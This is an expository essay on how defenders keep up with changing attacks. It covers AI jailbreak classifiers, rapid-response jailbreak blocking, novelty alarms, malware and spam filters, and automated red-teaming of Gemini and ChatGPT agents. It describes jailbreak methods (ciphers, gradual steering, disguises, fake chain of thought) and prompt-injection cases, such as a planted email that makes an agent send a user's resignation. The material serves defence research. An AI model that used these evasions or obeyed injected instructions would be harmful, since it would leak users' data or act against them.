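People who misuse language models can keep rewording a request, but the answer is useful to them only if it contains the harmful information. *Constitutional Classifiers*, developed by the AI company Anthropic, target that information (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is forbidden and allowed. The list for chemical weapons, for instance, forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals but allows explanations of school chemistry.

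A language model writes thousands of example questions and answers for each category. Other steps then translate and rephrase them and wrap them in known jailbreaks, so that the training data present the same content in many forms. One classifier trained on these examples checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer. Unlike active monitoring, the second classifier can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. The method still relies partly on attack patterns, since the training data include known jailbreaks and the first classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a code.

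Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than would be acceptable in a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a version that needed less computing. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on this later version with its small rise in refusals.

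A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported weaknesses in the 2025 design. Each of its classifiers checked only half of the conversation, and attackers could make each half look harmless by itself. The new design has an *exchange classifier*, which checks the answer together with the prompt. Later versions reduced the computing needed by running a less demanding classifier on every conversation and a better one only on the suspicious ones, about a tenth. The final version's first check is a *probe*, a simple formula that uses the model's own internal calculations and so needs very little extra computing.

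Testers now had eight forbidden questions. The table shows how many attacks got answers to more than five of them at half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Safeguard | Computing cost (exchange classifier = 100) | Prompts submitted by testers | Successful attacks | Per 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 67 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 100 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
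| Two stages | 19 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The final version scored below 3 on this scale and had the lowest rate of successful attacks. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. On real traffic it flagged 500 conversations per million, while the 2025 version caused 3,800 extra refusals per million.

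The evidence for the improvement is weaker than it looks from the prompt counts. At the old design's rate, we would expect about four successful attacks on the exchange classifier, and there would be two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The designs also protected different models, and the testers' rewards changed. All the figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own product, and they measure how hard the classifiers were to beat at the time, not how long they would last unchanged. The new weaknesses in the 2025 design suggest that it would have needed changes within a year or so.

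Disguising a request to get past the classifiers can make the answers worse, just as a spammer's odd wording sells fewer pills. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of the disguises on a test of hard science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, but only 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two disguises suggests that a better one may exist, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

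Testers took 27 hours on average to find each of the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions under the 2025 design, and 100 hours to find the one such attack on the exchange classifier. Experts working outside the reward scheme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools. A hundred hours is a lot of work for one person to replace a detected attack, but a jailbreak is text, and anyone can copy it once it is published. A drug seller who finds a willing bank can't share his account as easily, because every shop that uses it raises the risk that the bank will close it.

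## Can a defender who only reacts keep up?

Attackers can easily replace most attack patterns, so most defenders spend much of their time reacting. After an attack gets through, they study it and change their defences. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved that under certain conditions this does almost as well as the best fixed defence chosen in hindsight, though security experts often dismiss it as chasing the last attack.

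### A budget spread over possible attacks

The model is a graph. Each point is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path along these edges from a starting point, and the attacker collects a reward at every point he reaches.

The defender has a budget B and spreads it over the edges. Putting d(e) on edge e makes that step cost the attacker d(e)/w(e), where w(e) is the edge's *attack surface*, a measure of how hard it is to defend. For an attack *a* and a defence *d*,

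cost(a, d) = Σ d(e)/w(e)

where the sum runs over the edges in the attack. The attacker's profit is his rewards minus this cost. Spending therefore never blocks a step outright and only makes it more expensive.

Barth and colleagues give the example of a small data centre. The attacker can reach a web server worth 1 to him, and from there a database worth 9. The web server's attack surface is 1, and the database's is only 1/9 because it is much simpler to protect. With a budget of 2, the defender does best by spending 1 on each. Taking the web server alone then costs the attacker 1 and yields 1, while taking both costs 10 and yields 10. If the defender spends the whole budget on the web server, taking both costs the attacker only 2 and still yields 10. If the defender spends it all on the database, the attacker can take the web server at no cost.

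The game then repeats. In each round the defender sets the budget, and the attacker sees it before he chooses an attack. He also knows how the defender will respond, and he doesn't have to act rationally. The defender learns of an edge only after an attack has used it, and never learns the rewards.

### Three rounds of the update

The defender's method moves money towards the edges that attackers have used. Before round t, every edge seen so far gets the weight

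g^(n/w), with g = 1 + √(2 ln k / t)

where n is the number of attacks that have used the edge, w is its surface, and k is the number of edges seen so far. The defender divides the budget in proportion to the weights. As t grows, g approaches 1, so a single attack shifts less money than it did at the start.

Take two ways into a system, A and B, each with a surface of 1, and a budget of 100. The attacker uses A, then B, then A again:

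| Round | Budget on A | Budget on B | Attack | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | A | 50 |
| 4 | 61 | 39 | | |

In round 2 the defender knows only about edge A, so it spends its whole budget there and the attacker gets in through B. By round 3 each edge has been attacked once, so the defender splits the budget equally between them. Before round 4, g is 1.59, which gives A a weight of 1.59² = 2.52 and B a weight of 1.59.

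A defender who knew the three attacks in advance, but had to use one allocation for all of them, would have put all 100 on A. The attacks would then have cost the attacker 200 in total, compared with 50 against the reactive defender, who therefore did worse by an average of 50 per attack.

The theorem limits how large this gap can be. After T attacks, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds his average profit against any fixed defence by at most

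B × √(ln|E| / 2T) + B × (ln|E| + m) / T

where |E| is the number of edges in the whole system and m is the average of 1/w(e). In the example the limit is 90 per attack after three attacks, 7.6 after a hundred and 2.0 after a thousand. The term with m covers the defender's ignorance of the system, which costs little because each edge can come as a surprise only once. (The proof needs every surface to be at least 1. The data centre meets this condition if the budget is counted as 18 and the surfaces as 9 and 1, which leaves all the costs unchanged.)

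No reactive method can do much better. If an attacker tosses a coin to choose between edges A and B every time, past attacks don't help predict the next one, and any reactive defender with a budget of 100 costs the attacker 50 on average. Yet by the end, one edge will by chance have been attacked somewhat more often, and a fixed defence chosen in hindsight would have done better by favouring it.

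Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for the attacker's return, his total rewards divided by his total costs, but this guarantee becomes useful only after many more attacks. With two edges of surface 1, it takes about 28,000 attacks to guarantee that the attacker's return is within 10% of his return against the best fixed defence. A mail service receives that many in a week, but a company that suffers five intrusions a year would take 5,600 years to reach that number.

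Reacting can also beat planning. Suppose a system has ten equally exposed targets and only one contains anything valuable. A planner who doesn't know which one must spread the budget evenly, which makes the attacker's return ten times what it would be if the planner knew. The reactive defender learns which target is valuable by watching where the attacks go.

### When the best fixed defence is a poor one

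The theorem compares the reactive defender with a fixed defence, and attackers who abandon detected patterns can make every fixed defence ineffective. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attacks and uses a different edge each time. A fixed defence with a budget of 100 can make these attacks cost only 1 each on average, even if the defender knows every attack in advance. The reactive defender protects each edge only after it has been attacked, so it costs the attacker nothing. The gap of 1 per attack is well within the theorem's limit, even though neither defence is any use.

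The result is different if the 100 attacks share a step, just as pill shops with different names and domains all had to take card payments. Suppose each attack uses a new edge followed by the same second edge, and every edge has a surface of 1. The reactive defender has half its budget on the shared edge by the second attack, 88% by the tenth and 99% by the twentieth, and nobody has to work out in advance that this edge matters.

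A single switch can be almost as bad as constant novelty. Suppose the attacker uses A 500 times and then B 500 times. The best fixed defence makes an average attack cost 50, and the reactive defender nearly matches it by protecting A well in the first half and B hardly at all in the second. After 400 attacks on B, only 2% of the budget has moved there, because the method counts old attacks as heavily as recent ones. In their conclusion, Barth and colleagues advise companies to discount past attacks exponentially, which the method doesn't do. They also mention, without giving details, that a modified bound holds against a planner who may change the allocation a fixed number of times. That planner is a better benchmark for this problem than a fixed defence.

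Barth and colleagues state two conditions for the theorem. First, no single attack can be catastrophic, because the defender must survive an attack to learn from it. Second, the defender must be able to move the budget freely. Money for test accounts or staff time may be that flexible, but an expert on payment fraud can't quickly become an expert on malware. The model also assumes that the defender sees every attack, and the exact path it took, before the next one starts. Spam filtering doesn't meet this assumption, because the filter's log omits the messages it missed and a spammer can send a million of them before anyone looks.

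### From noticing to deployment

Outside the model, reacting to a new attack pattern takes four steps. Someone has to notice it, label enough examples, write a rule or retrain the classifier, and then test and deploy the result. Let R be the total time this takes and L the time for which attackers would go on using the pattern if nobody blocked it. If attacks arrive at a steady rate, the response can stop at most

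1 − R/L

of them, and none if R is longer than L. The first two rows below use the median life of a reported phishing page and the average length of a phishing attack from the studies described earlier.

| L | R = 1 hour | R = 20 hours | R = 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 hours | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 hours | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 10 days | 99.6% | 92% | 0% |
| 1 year | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 92% |

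The two phishing figures probably underestimate L, because hosting companies and others were already taking pages down. Still, a defender who needs 20 hours should target the features phishing pages share and leave individual addresses to an automatic blocklist.

The slowest step accounts for most of a defender's response time. Suppose a mail service takes 72 hours to notice a new kind of spam, 4 to label examples, 2 to retrain its filter, and 12 to test and deploy it, or 90 hours in all. If the spammers use that pattern for ten days, the service can stop 62.5% of the messages. Retraining twice as fast raises that to only 62.9%, but noticing twice as fast raises it to 77.5%. Noticing is also the hardest step to measure, since nobody knows when an attack began until they have found it.

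### Blocking a family of jailbreaks after one example

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues applied this approach to language models. People had publicly broken even strong jailbreak defences within hours of release, so the researchers proposed that companies watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block the whole family each one belongs to, instead of trying to build a defence that resists every attack.

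They tested this with six jailbreak methods. One hides the request in a cipher, another fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers, and another steers a conversation towards a forbidden subject in small steps. The defender saw as few as one successful example of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per method, in the same style but asking for other harmful things, a step the researchers call *jailbreak proliferation*. The best of five defences used these imitations and a set of harmless prompts to retrain a classifier that checks users' prompts.

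After the defender had seen one example of each method, new jailbreaks of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Peng and colleagues also tried altered versions that the defender had not seen, such as Morse code where the original used a simpler cipher. These succeeded less than 1/15 as often as before. Across both tests, 12% of attacks succeeded when the researchers trained the classifier on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when they trained it on the full set of imitations.

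Another of the five defences used a language model to write signatures. The signatures worked well against jailbreaks of the same kind but lost much more of their effect on the altered versions, just as a spam rule that matches "V1agra" can miss other spellings.

The researchers had prepared the altered versions in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the updated classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method might find ways to exploit it. They also assume that the company can recognise a harmful answer soon after sending it, and they don't measure how long any step takes. Like Barth and colleagues, they consider reacting unsuitable where a single failure does great damage. Reacting works better where an attacker needs a long series of answers, or where people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for anything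 dangerous.

The models in the experiment, GPT-4o and two small open ones, are now old. Sharma, one of the researchers, later led the work on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which also learn from examples written by a model but are meant to resist new jailbreaks. Sangfor's later commercial system is closer to rapid response, with automated updates that took up to a day for each new threat.

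### Retraining malware classifiers every month

Malware researchers have tested reactive defences over much longer periods. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained classifiers on apps from 2012 and tested them on apps from July 2013 to the end of 2018. A classifier they never updated missed 38% of the malware on average. They gave the others a fixed number of newly labelled apps each month, retrained them, and tested them on the next month's apps.

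The method is *active learning*, which uses the classifier to help choose what people should label. Usually, these are the apps whose classification is least certain. Chen and colleagues used a measure of similarity instead. They trained a network to place apps from the same malware family very close together, apps from different families fairly close, and harmless apps far from all malware. A new app goes to the analysts if it isn't close enough to the known apps that share its predicted label. The researchers also continued training the existing network each month instead of training a new one from scratch, because a few hundred new apps would otherwise have little influence among tens of thousands of old ones.

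The table shows the share of malware that each approach missed, and includes the strongest of the usual methods for comparison. A second test used newer apps, with initial training on data from 2019. False positive rates were below 1% throughout.

| Apps labelled per month | 2013–2018, usual method | 2013–2018, new method | 2020–2021, usual method | 2020–2021, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 15% | 49% | 28% |
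| 100 | 15% | 14% | 43% | 27% |
| 200 | 14% | 9% | 40% | 28% |
| 400 | 13% | 8% | 35% | 21% |

Labelling 50 apps a month, a little over 1% of the new apps in 2013, thus more than halved the amount of malware that a classifier missed without updates. Further labels helped much less. On the newer apps, going from 50 to 200 labels a month made no difference to the new method, and even with 400 it missed a fifth of the malware.

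Averages can also obscure months when a detector performs badly. With 200 labels a month, the usual method missed over 20% of malware in each of nine months. Chen and colleagues' method recovered faster from a rise in misses because it sent the analysts samples from the malware family causing most of them.

These results are probably better than a company could achieve. The simulated analysts answered immediately, using VirusTotal results from years later, when antivirus products had had time to agree. Even with these advantages, if a new kind of malware appeared just after an update, the classifier could not learn about it for a month.

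Several successors try to shorten or avoid that wait. In *HYDRA*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) criticise methods that respond only after performance has dropped. Their classifier looks at which functions in an app call which others, because they expect malware authors to rewrite individual functions more often than the overall plan. Ransomware, for example, has to find files, encrypt them and demand money in every version. The classifier also predicts labels for new apps and uses them to match those apps with similar old ones. The researchers report lower error rates than earlier methods while using up to 87.5% fewer labels. Defenders still have to react, though with less work, because the classifier needs some labelled apps from the new period.

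### The price of labels

Every method so far depends on someone labelling the new samples. *CITADEL* (2025) puts the number of new Android malware samples at nearly 300,000 a month. Labelling even a tenth of them, at ten minutes each, would take 5,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for about thirty analysts. *CITADEL* reports better results than earlier methods with 40% of the labels.

In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) compared many ways to reduce the number of labels needed, using the same data for each. They used 1.5 million Windows files, with monthly updates, and about 210,000 Android apps, with quarterly updates. The table gives the average share of malware that one type of classifier caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless programs.

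| How the classifier learned from new samples | Windows | Android |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 57% | 72% |
| Its own labels for the 10% it was surest of | 52% | 72% |
| Human labels for a well-chosen 1% | 69% | 74% |
| Human labels for a random 10% | 79% | 76% |
| Human labels for a well-chosen 10% | 85% | 81% |
| Human labels for everything | 87% | 83% |

Labelling a well-chosen tenth of the samples was thus nearly as good as labelling them all. The method behind the "well-chosen" rows selects samples whose classification is uncertain and that differ from one another, so that analysts don't label many copies of the same program. When very few samples were labelled, a bad choice could do harm. One method that picked 1% of the Android apps for variety alone left the classifier slightly worse than no update.

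Training the classifier only on its own labels didn't help on either dataset, and using more of them on the Windows files lowered detection to 48%. Weekly self-training had worked on the jailbreaks of 2023, which changed in small steps. Minnei and colleagues found that a classifier's own labels became useful once people had labelled 1% or 2% of the new samples. *ADAPT* (2025), which relies mainly on the classifier's own labels, also says that they can delay the effects of drift but that human labels may eventually be needed.

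A classifier that trains on its own incorrect labels can get steadily worse. Chen, Ding and Wagner recount that later researchers found this happened quickly to DroidEvolver, a malware detector designed to work without human labels, even with no attacker involved. An attacker could speed up the process by sending a detector borderline samples that it is likely to mislabel, or by filing false reports if the service learns from user complaints.

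An attacker can even mislead a defender with genuine attacks. Barth and colleagues' method responds to the number of attacks on each edge, regardless of their value to the attacker. If he makes 900 pointless attacks through A and 100 valuable ones through B, the defender spends most of the budget on A. The theorem still holds because, in the model, the 900 attacks cost him a lot. But a spammer spends almost nothing on decoy messages that all end up in the junk folder.

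### Alarms for new kinds of attack

An alarm that recognises unfamiliar attacks would shorten the first step, noticing. It would have to tell a new method from an old one that has merely become popular again, because the defender already has examples of the old one. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* sets out such an alarm, called Persist-3, for jailbreaks. It assumes that the company has stored prompts from each method it knows, together with the values that the protected model computes internally when it reads them. For a new prompt x and a known method k,

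p_k(x) = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as unusual as x) / (n_k + 1)

where n_k is the number of stored prompts and "unusual" means far from that method's average. If there are 99 stored prompts and only four are at least as unusual as the new one, p_k is 0.05. The evidence against method k is −ln p_k, here 3.0. For prompts that really do come from method k, it averages about 1.

Persist-3 averages this evidence over the last ten prompts, separately for each known method. It raises the alarm if the lowest average stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row, so one known method that explains the prompts well is enough to prevent an alarm. With a threshold of 2, averages of 3.0 and 1.1 against two known methods cause no alarm, but averages of 3.0 and 2.6 do if they last for three prompts.

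The paper proves that while all the recent prompts come from one known method, this rule's chance of raising a false alarm at any given moment has an upper limit, which falls quickly as the threshold rises. With 99 stored prompts and typical evidence of 1, the limit is 36% for a threshold of 2 and 1.6% for a threshold of 3. These limits are loose, and the tests produced no false alarm in 1,835 streams of prompts from a single known method. The paper also proves that the chance of detecting a new method approaches certainty as the alarm averages over more prompts, but only if the new method's prompts look clearly different from those of every known method.

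The Persist-3 alarm detected the new jailbreak method in 46% of the test streams. An alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%, but prompts from before the change can influence it for a long time. A new method's distance from its nearest known relative predicted almost perfectly how often Persist-3 detected it, with close relatives detected least often. Missing close relatives matters less than it seems to, because a classifier trained on the known method may already catch them. But distance from known jailbreaks doesn't measure whether an attack gets through, so a close relative that beats the classifier could also escape the alarm.

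The researchers also replayed recorded attacks against existing jailbreak detectors. After an alarm, every further prompt in the stream went to a stricter review, which they assumed would prevent any harmful answer. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 alone stopped 30% of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded. Adding Persist-3 raised this to 37% and sent 12% of the prompts in those streams to extra review. The accumulating alarm raised it to 40% and sent 16% to extra review.

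The proofs assume that prompts arrive independently and that the attacker stays with one method for at least twelve prompts. Detection got worse when new jailbreaks were mixed with known ones, which an attacker could easily do on purpose. The alarm also takes only attacks as input, so a company would first have to separate them from its ordinary traffic, and its detector is most likely to miss new jailbreaks.

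## Can a defender train for the next pattern before it appears?

A defender who only reacts learns about each new pattern from its first victims. Training a classifier on attacks that nobody has sent yet could protect those victims too, if the defender can guess what the attacks will look like. An operator who blocks "Viagra" can easily guess that spammers will try "V1agra" and add it to the training data in advance. It is harder to guess that they will one day hide the name in a picture.

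In *Proactive Defense for Evolving Cyber Threats* (2011), Colbaugh and Glass tested two ways of preparing for new attacks. One uses what a classifier learned from old attacks to help it detect a new kind with few known examples. The other trains the classifier on invented attacks.

### Carrying over knowledge from old attacks

The transfer method works with network connections and their features. Each connection i gets an estimated label dᵢ and each feature j a weight cⱼ, and for both of these 1 means innocent and −1 means malicious. If Xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in connection i, the program looks for the labels and weights that minimise

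Σ Xᵢⱼ(dᵢ − cⱼ)² + Σ_old (dᵢ − ½yᵢ)² + 3 Σ_new (dᵢ − yᵢ)² + 5 Σ (cⱼ − wⱼ)²

where yᵢ is the true label of a training example. An expert sets wⱼ to 1 or −1 for a few features that are clearly innocent or malicious, and it is 0 for the rest. The first sum grows when a connection and one of its features get different values, so the program tries to make them agree. The other sums keep the estimates close to what people already know. The factors ½ and 3 make the examples of the new attack count for more than the old ones. (In the tests, Colbaugh and Glass used a variant of the first sum that works better with few examples.)

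Suppose an old attack sent malformed packets, and a new one also sends them but connects to an unusual port. The old attack's label moves the weight for malformed packets towards −1. That weight moves the new attack's inferred label towards −1, which then moves the weight for the unusual port in the same direction. The classifier starts to treat the port as a sign of an attack before anyone has labelled an attack that uses it.

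Colbaugh and Glass tested this on KDD Cup 99, a public collection of network connections. In one test the old attacks were attempts to get unauthorised remote access, and the new ones were denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a computer with traffic. In another test they swapped the two. The program learned from 50 labelled connections for detecting the old attacks, 2 to 60 for detecting the new ones, and an expert's list of four features. It was more accurate than two standard classifiers, and its lead was largest when it had the fewest examples of the new attack.

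The method needs at least a little data from the new attack to do this well, so it is closer to a fast reaction than a prediction. The test also swapped the two attacks, so time played no part in it. The results are evidence that two different kinds of attack can share useful features, but they don't show that next year's attacks will share them with this year's.

### Training on invented spam

Colbaugh and Glass's other method needs no example of the new attack. They describe spammers as changing their mode of attack slowly, for instance from plain advertisements to advertisements padded with innocent words, but producing individual messages in that mode quickly. In many of the mathematical models they studied, the mode was the easiest thing to predict. So in the method they propose, analysts name the likely next mode, a program generates synthetic attacks of that kind, and the filter trains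 on these together with real mail.

They tried this on the linguistics mailing list that Dalvi and colleagues had used. After cleaning, the data had 468 spam messages and 526 legitimate ones, and they trained on a random half. For the harder tests, they expanded the other half with 263 more legitimate messages and 234 spam messages disguised with extra words, so the test set had 468 spam and 526 legitimate messages. The table gives averages over ten random splits.

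| Filter | Spam in the test | Caught | Missed | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 234, none disguised | 215 | 19 | 1 of 263 |
| Ordinary | 468, half disguised | 215 | 253 | 2 of 526 |
| Trained on synthetic attacks | 468, half disguised | 428 | 40 | 2 of 526 |

The ordinary filter missed all 234 disguised messages. The filter trained on synthetic attacks missed only 40 messages of any kind, so it caught at least 194 of the disguised ones. It raised no more false alarms than the ordinary filter, and it didn't need the detailed knowledge of the spammer's costs that Dalvi's adjusted filter required.

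But the defender was told in advance what kind of attack to expect. The program that made the training examples and the simulated spammer both added words to get past a naive Bayes filter, and the defender didn't know only exactly how the spammer would do it. Colbaugh and Glass's slides from July 2011 show the same results but list two modes of attack, added words and synonyms. Even if the filter trained on both, the list included the attack that the spammer used. The experiment therefore can't show how often analysts would predict the right mode.

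The simulated spammer was also trying to beat the ordinary filter. Once the operator installed the new filter, a real spammer would try to beat that one instead, but the experiment ends before this happens.

### A new variation or a new kind?

Training a spam filter on synthetic examples of padded messages should help it catch a spammer who pads with "seminar" instead of "syntax", since that is a variation of a known attack. The same examples may be useless against a spammer who replaces the text with a picture, which is a new kind of attack, at least for a filter that reads only text.

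*Early Stage Malware Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) compares the two situations for malware by repeatedly training a detector without one whole family or one narrower variant, then testing it on the malware left out. For every missing variant, the detector was over 89% accurate within the first second after the program started. Accuracy tended to be lower for missing families. On Trojans, which get onto a computer by posing as something harmless, it rose considerably as the program kept running, probably because the detector had not been trained on this way of arriving, but some of what Trojans do later resembles other malware. The missing families were not necessarily newer than the others, so the paper tested detection of unfamiliar malware rather than future malware.

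What counts as a new attack pattern depends on what the defence measures. A defender who measures things that attackers can't easily replace will therefore face fewer new patterns and have less to predict.

Colbaugh and Glass go further and argue that a defender who anticipates attacks can make the attackers more predictable. Their slides cite earlier work on games like rock-paper-scissors, where players who only react to each other's past moves can end up playing unpredictably. They say their own analysis shows that many forms of proactive learning lead to predictable play instead, so a defender can extrapolate a short way ahead. But rock-paper-scissors has a fixed list of moves, while spammers can invent new ones, such as putting their text in a picture.

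Colbaugh and Glass's 2012 report of the same title makes a more modest case for prediction, based on how ideas and protests spread. Earlier research suggests that nobody can forecast a film's revenue from its cast and genre, but they found that the pattern of online discussion before the release does predict it. Similarly, a defender might be better at spotting which of this month's new attacks is catching on than at imagining one that doesn't exist yet.

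### Training against the attacker's best reply

The reaction missing from Colbaugh and Glass's spam test is central to the game designed by Brückner and Scheffer, in which the defender commits to a filter first and the sender then responds to it. The filter gives a message with features x the score w·x, which is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and flags it if the score is positive. The sender sees the weights and changes each message to the version x′ that minimises

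ℓ(w·x′) + (ρ/2)‖x′ − x‖²

Here ℓ is his loss from a high score, ‖x′ − x‖² is the squared distance between the new message and the old one, and ρ sets how expensive changes are. The defender looks for the weights that will work best after the sender has replied:

minimise over w: (1/n) Σ L(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (r/2)‖w‖²

subject to each xᵢ′ being the sender's best reply to w

where n is the number of training messages, L is the penalty for a wrong answer on a message with true label yᵢ, and r discourages large weights.

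This is hard to solve because every change to the weights changes all the sender's replies. Brückner and Scheffer make it manageable by assuming that the sender can alter any feature by any amount. His best reply then always moves the message directly against the weights. In the simplest version, where his loss equals the score, it is

x′ = x − w/ρ

which lowers the score of every message by ‖w‖²/ρ.

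Suppose a spam message contains four suspicious words. One filter gives one word a weight of 4 and ignores the rest, and another gives each word a weight of 1. Both score the message at 4. But ‖w‖² is 16 for the first filter and 4 for the second, so if ρ is 8, the spammer can lower the score by 2 against the first and only 0.5 against the second. Training against the spammer's reply favours filters that rely on many weak clues, because the spammer gains less by removing any one of them.

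Brückner and Scheffer trained their filters on old mail and tested them on 20 successive batches of later mail from each of four collections, which gives 80 comparisons. Their most successful version assumes that the sender stops caring about a message's score once it is well below zero. The table shows how often this version's F1 score was significantly better or worse than that of other filters.

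| Compared with | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, an ordinary classifier | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression, another ordinary classifier | 57 | 5 |
| Filter designed for a sender who wants to do the most damage | 48 | 9 |
| Filter designed for a sender who can't see the defender's choice | 16 | 14 |

Filters worked better when they were trained against a spammer with his own aims than against one who only wanted to make the filter fail. It made hardly any difference whether the spammer could see the filter before responding.

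*Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues, 2024) reports two related studies from 2012 that measured how filters' performance declined over time. In Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer's study, the F1 score of ordinary spam filters fell by up to 17%, compared with up to 7% for filters built to anticipate attackers' reactions. In Colbaugh and Glass's study, the accuracy of a naive Bayes filter dropped from 97% to 75% over four years, while a filter trained for the worst case stayed above 95%. An operator who retrains regularly would gain less from training for future attacks than these comparisons suggest, because retraining also slows the decline.

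The model's weak point is its assumption about the sender's costs. It treats every word alike, so deleting "Viagra" costs him no more than adding "syntax", although he may sell fewer pills without the product's name. It also lets him remove a third of a word, which is impossible in a real message. Brückner and Scheffer chose the value of ρ that worked best on samples of the old mail, rather than estimating it from spammers' actual costs. The choice strongly affects the sender in the model, who adds or deletes about 32 words per spam message when ρ is 4 and fewer than two when it is 1,024. The study compares the filters' accuracy on later mail, but it doesn't check whether spammers made the changes the model predicted.

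### Automated attackers at Google and OpenAI

AI companies now use programs to invent attacks on their own models and train the models to resist them. Most of this work concerns prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in an email that makes an AI agent send its user's private data to the attacker.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models against new attacks in advance. The company's attack programs test hidden instructions on a model and keep improving the ones that work. Producing a highly successful attack on an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10. For Gemini 2.5, the researchers generated thousands of successful attacks, paired each with an answer that ignored the hidden instruction and did what the user had asked, and trained the model on the pairs.

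On 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. But the attack programs then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, and many of these worked. The table shows how often attacks got the model to give away a passport number. The training had included attacks that used the email tool but none that used the calendar.

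| Attack program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which writes ordinary sentences | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic, which also writes sentences | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search, which builds random-looking text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Defences tested only against known attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. In this case the defender already knew the kind of attack, because these three programs had helped produce the training data. The training stopped nearly all the random-looking attacks, but TAP could still find sentences that worked. Adding a warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information, reduced TAP's success rate with the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. Such a warning can also stop the model from sharing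 information when the user wants it to. The tests covered only the model, not the other safeguards in Google's products.

OpenAI has used a similar method for its Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type on a user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack the agent by rewarding it for successful attacks. The attacker can try an idea in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one attack it found, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks and gave the new version to all Atlas users. It published no success rates from before or after the retraining, so outsiders can't judge how much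 it helped.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a successor to this attacker. The company trained GPT-Red alongside defending models that earned rewards for resisting its attacks while still finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. In scenarios it hadn't trained on, it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1, an older model, in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers.

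OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One version of that model, Sol, failed on only 0.05% of the attacks that GPT-Red delivered directly in the chat. Attacks hidden in other content succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against two other versions, Terra and Luna. The Decoder points out that at such rates, a good number of attacks get through when someone tries hundreds of times. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, 100 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

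OpenAI measured all these rates on its own models, and GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could still adjust an attack after seeing the model's answer, but it had not been trained to exploit that model's weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 looked much safer before its attackers started afresh, so a stricter test would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 and then measure its success rate.

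### Did the anticipated attacks ever arrive?

OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was discovering new attack strategies before they appeared in the wild, including some that had not come up in its human testing or in outside reports. An early version of GPT-Red later found another, which OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought, in which hidden text imitates the model's own reasoning. It worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated attacker can evidently find methods its makers hadn't thought of. But OpenAI doesn't report that real attackers later used any of them, and without such evidence the company can't know whether it was early or was preparing for attacks that would never have come.

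Researchers have rarely studied predictions of future attack patterns. For malware, the *Survey of Machine Learning Techniques for Malware Analysis* (2017) found only a couple of attempts to predict future variants. A 2024 study by Bošanský and colleagues, several of whom worked for the antivirus company Avast, comes closest to a test. They asked whether adding predicted malware to the training data would help a classifier detect the real malware of the next month or week.

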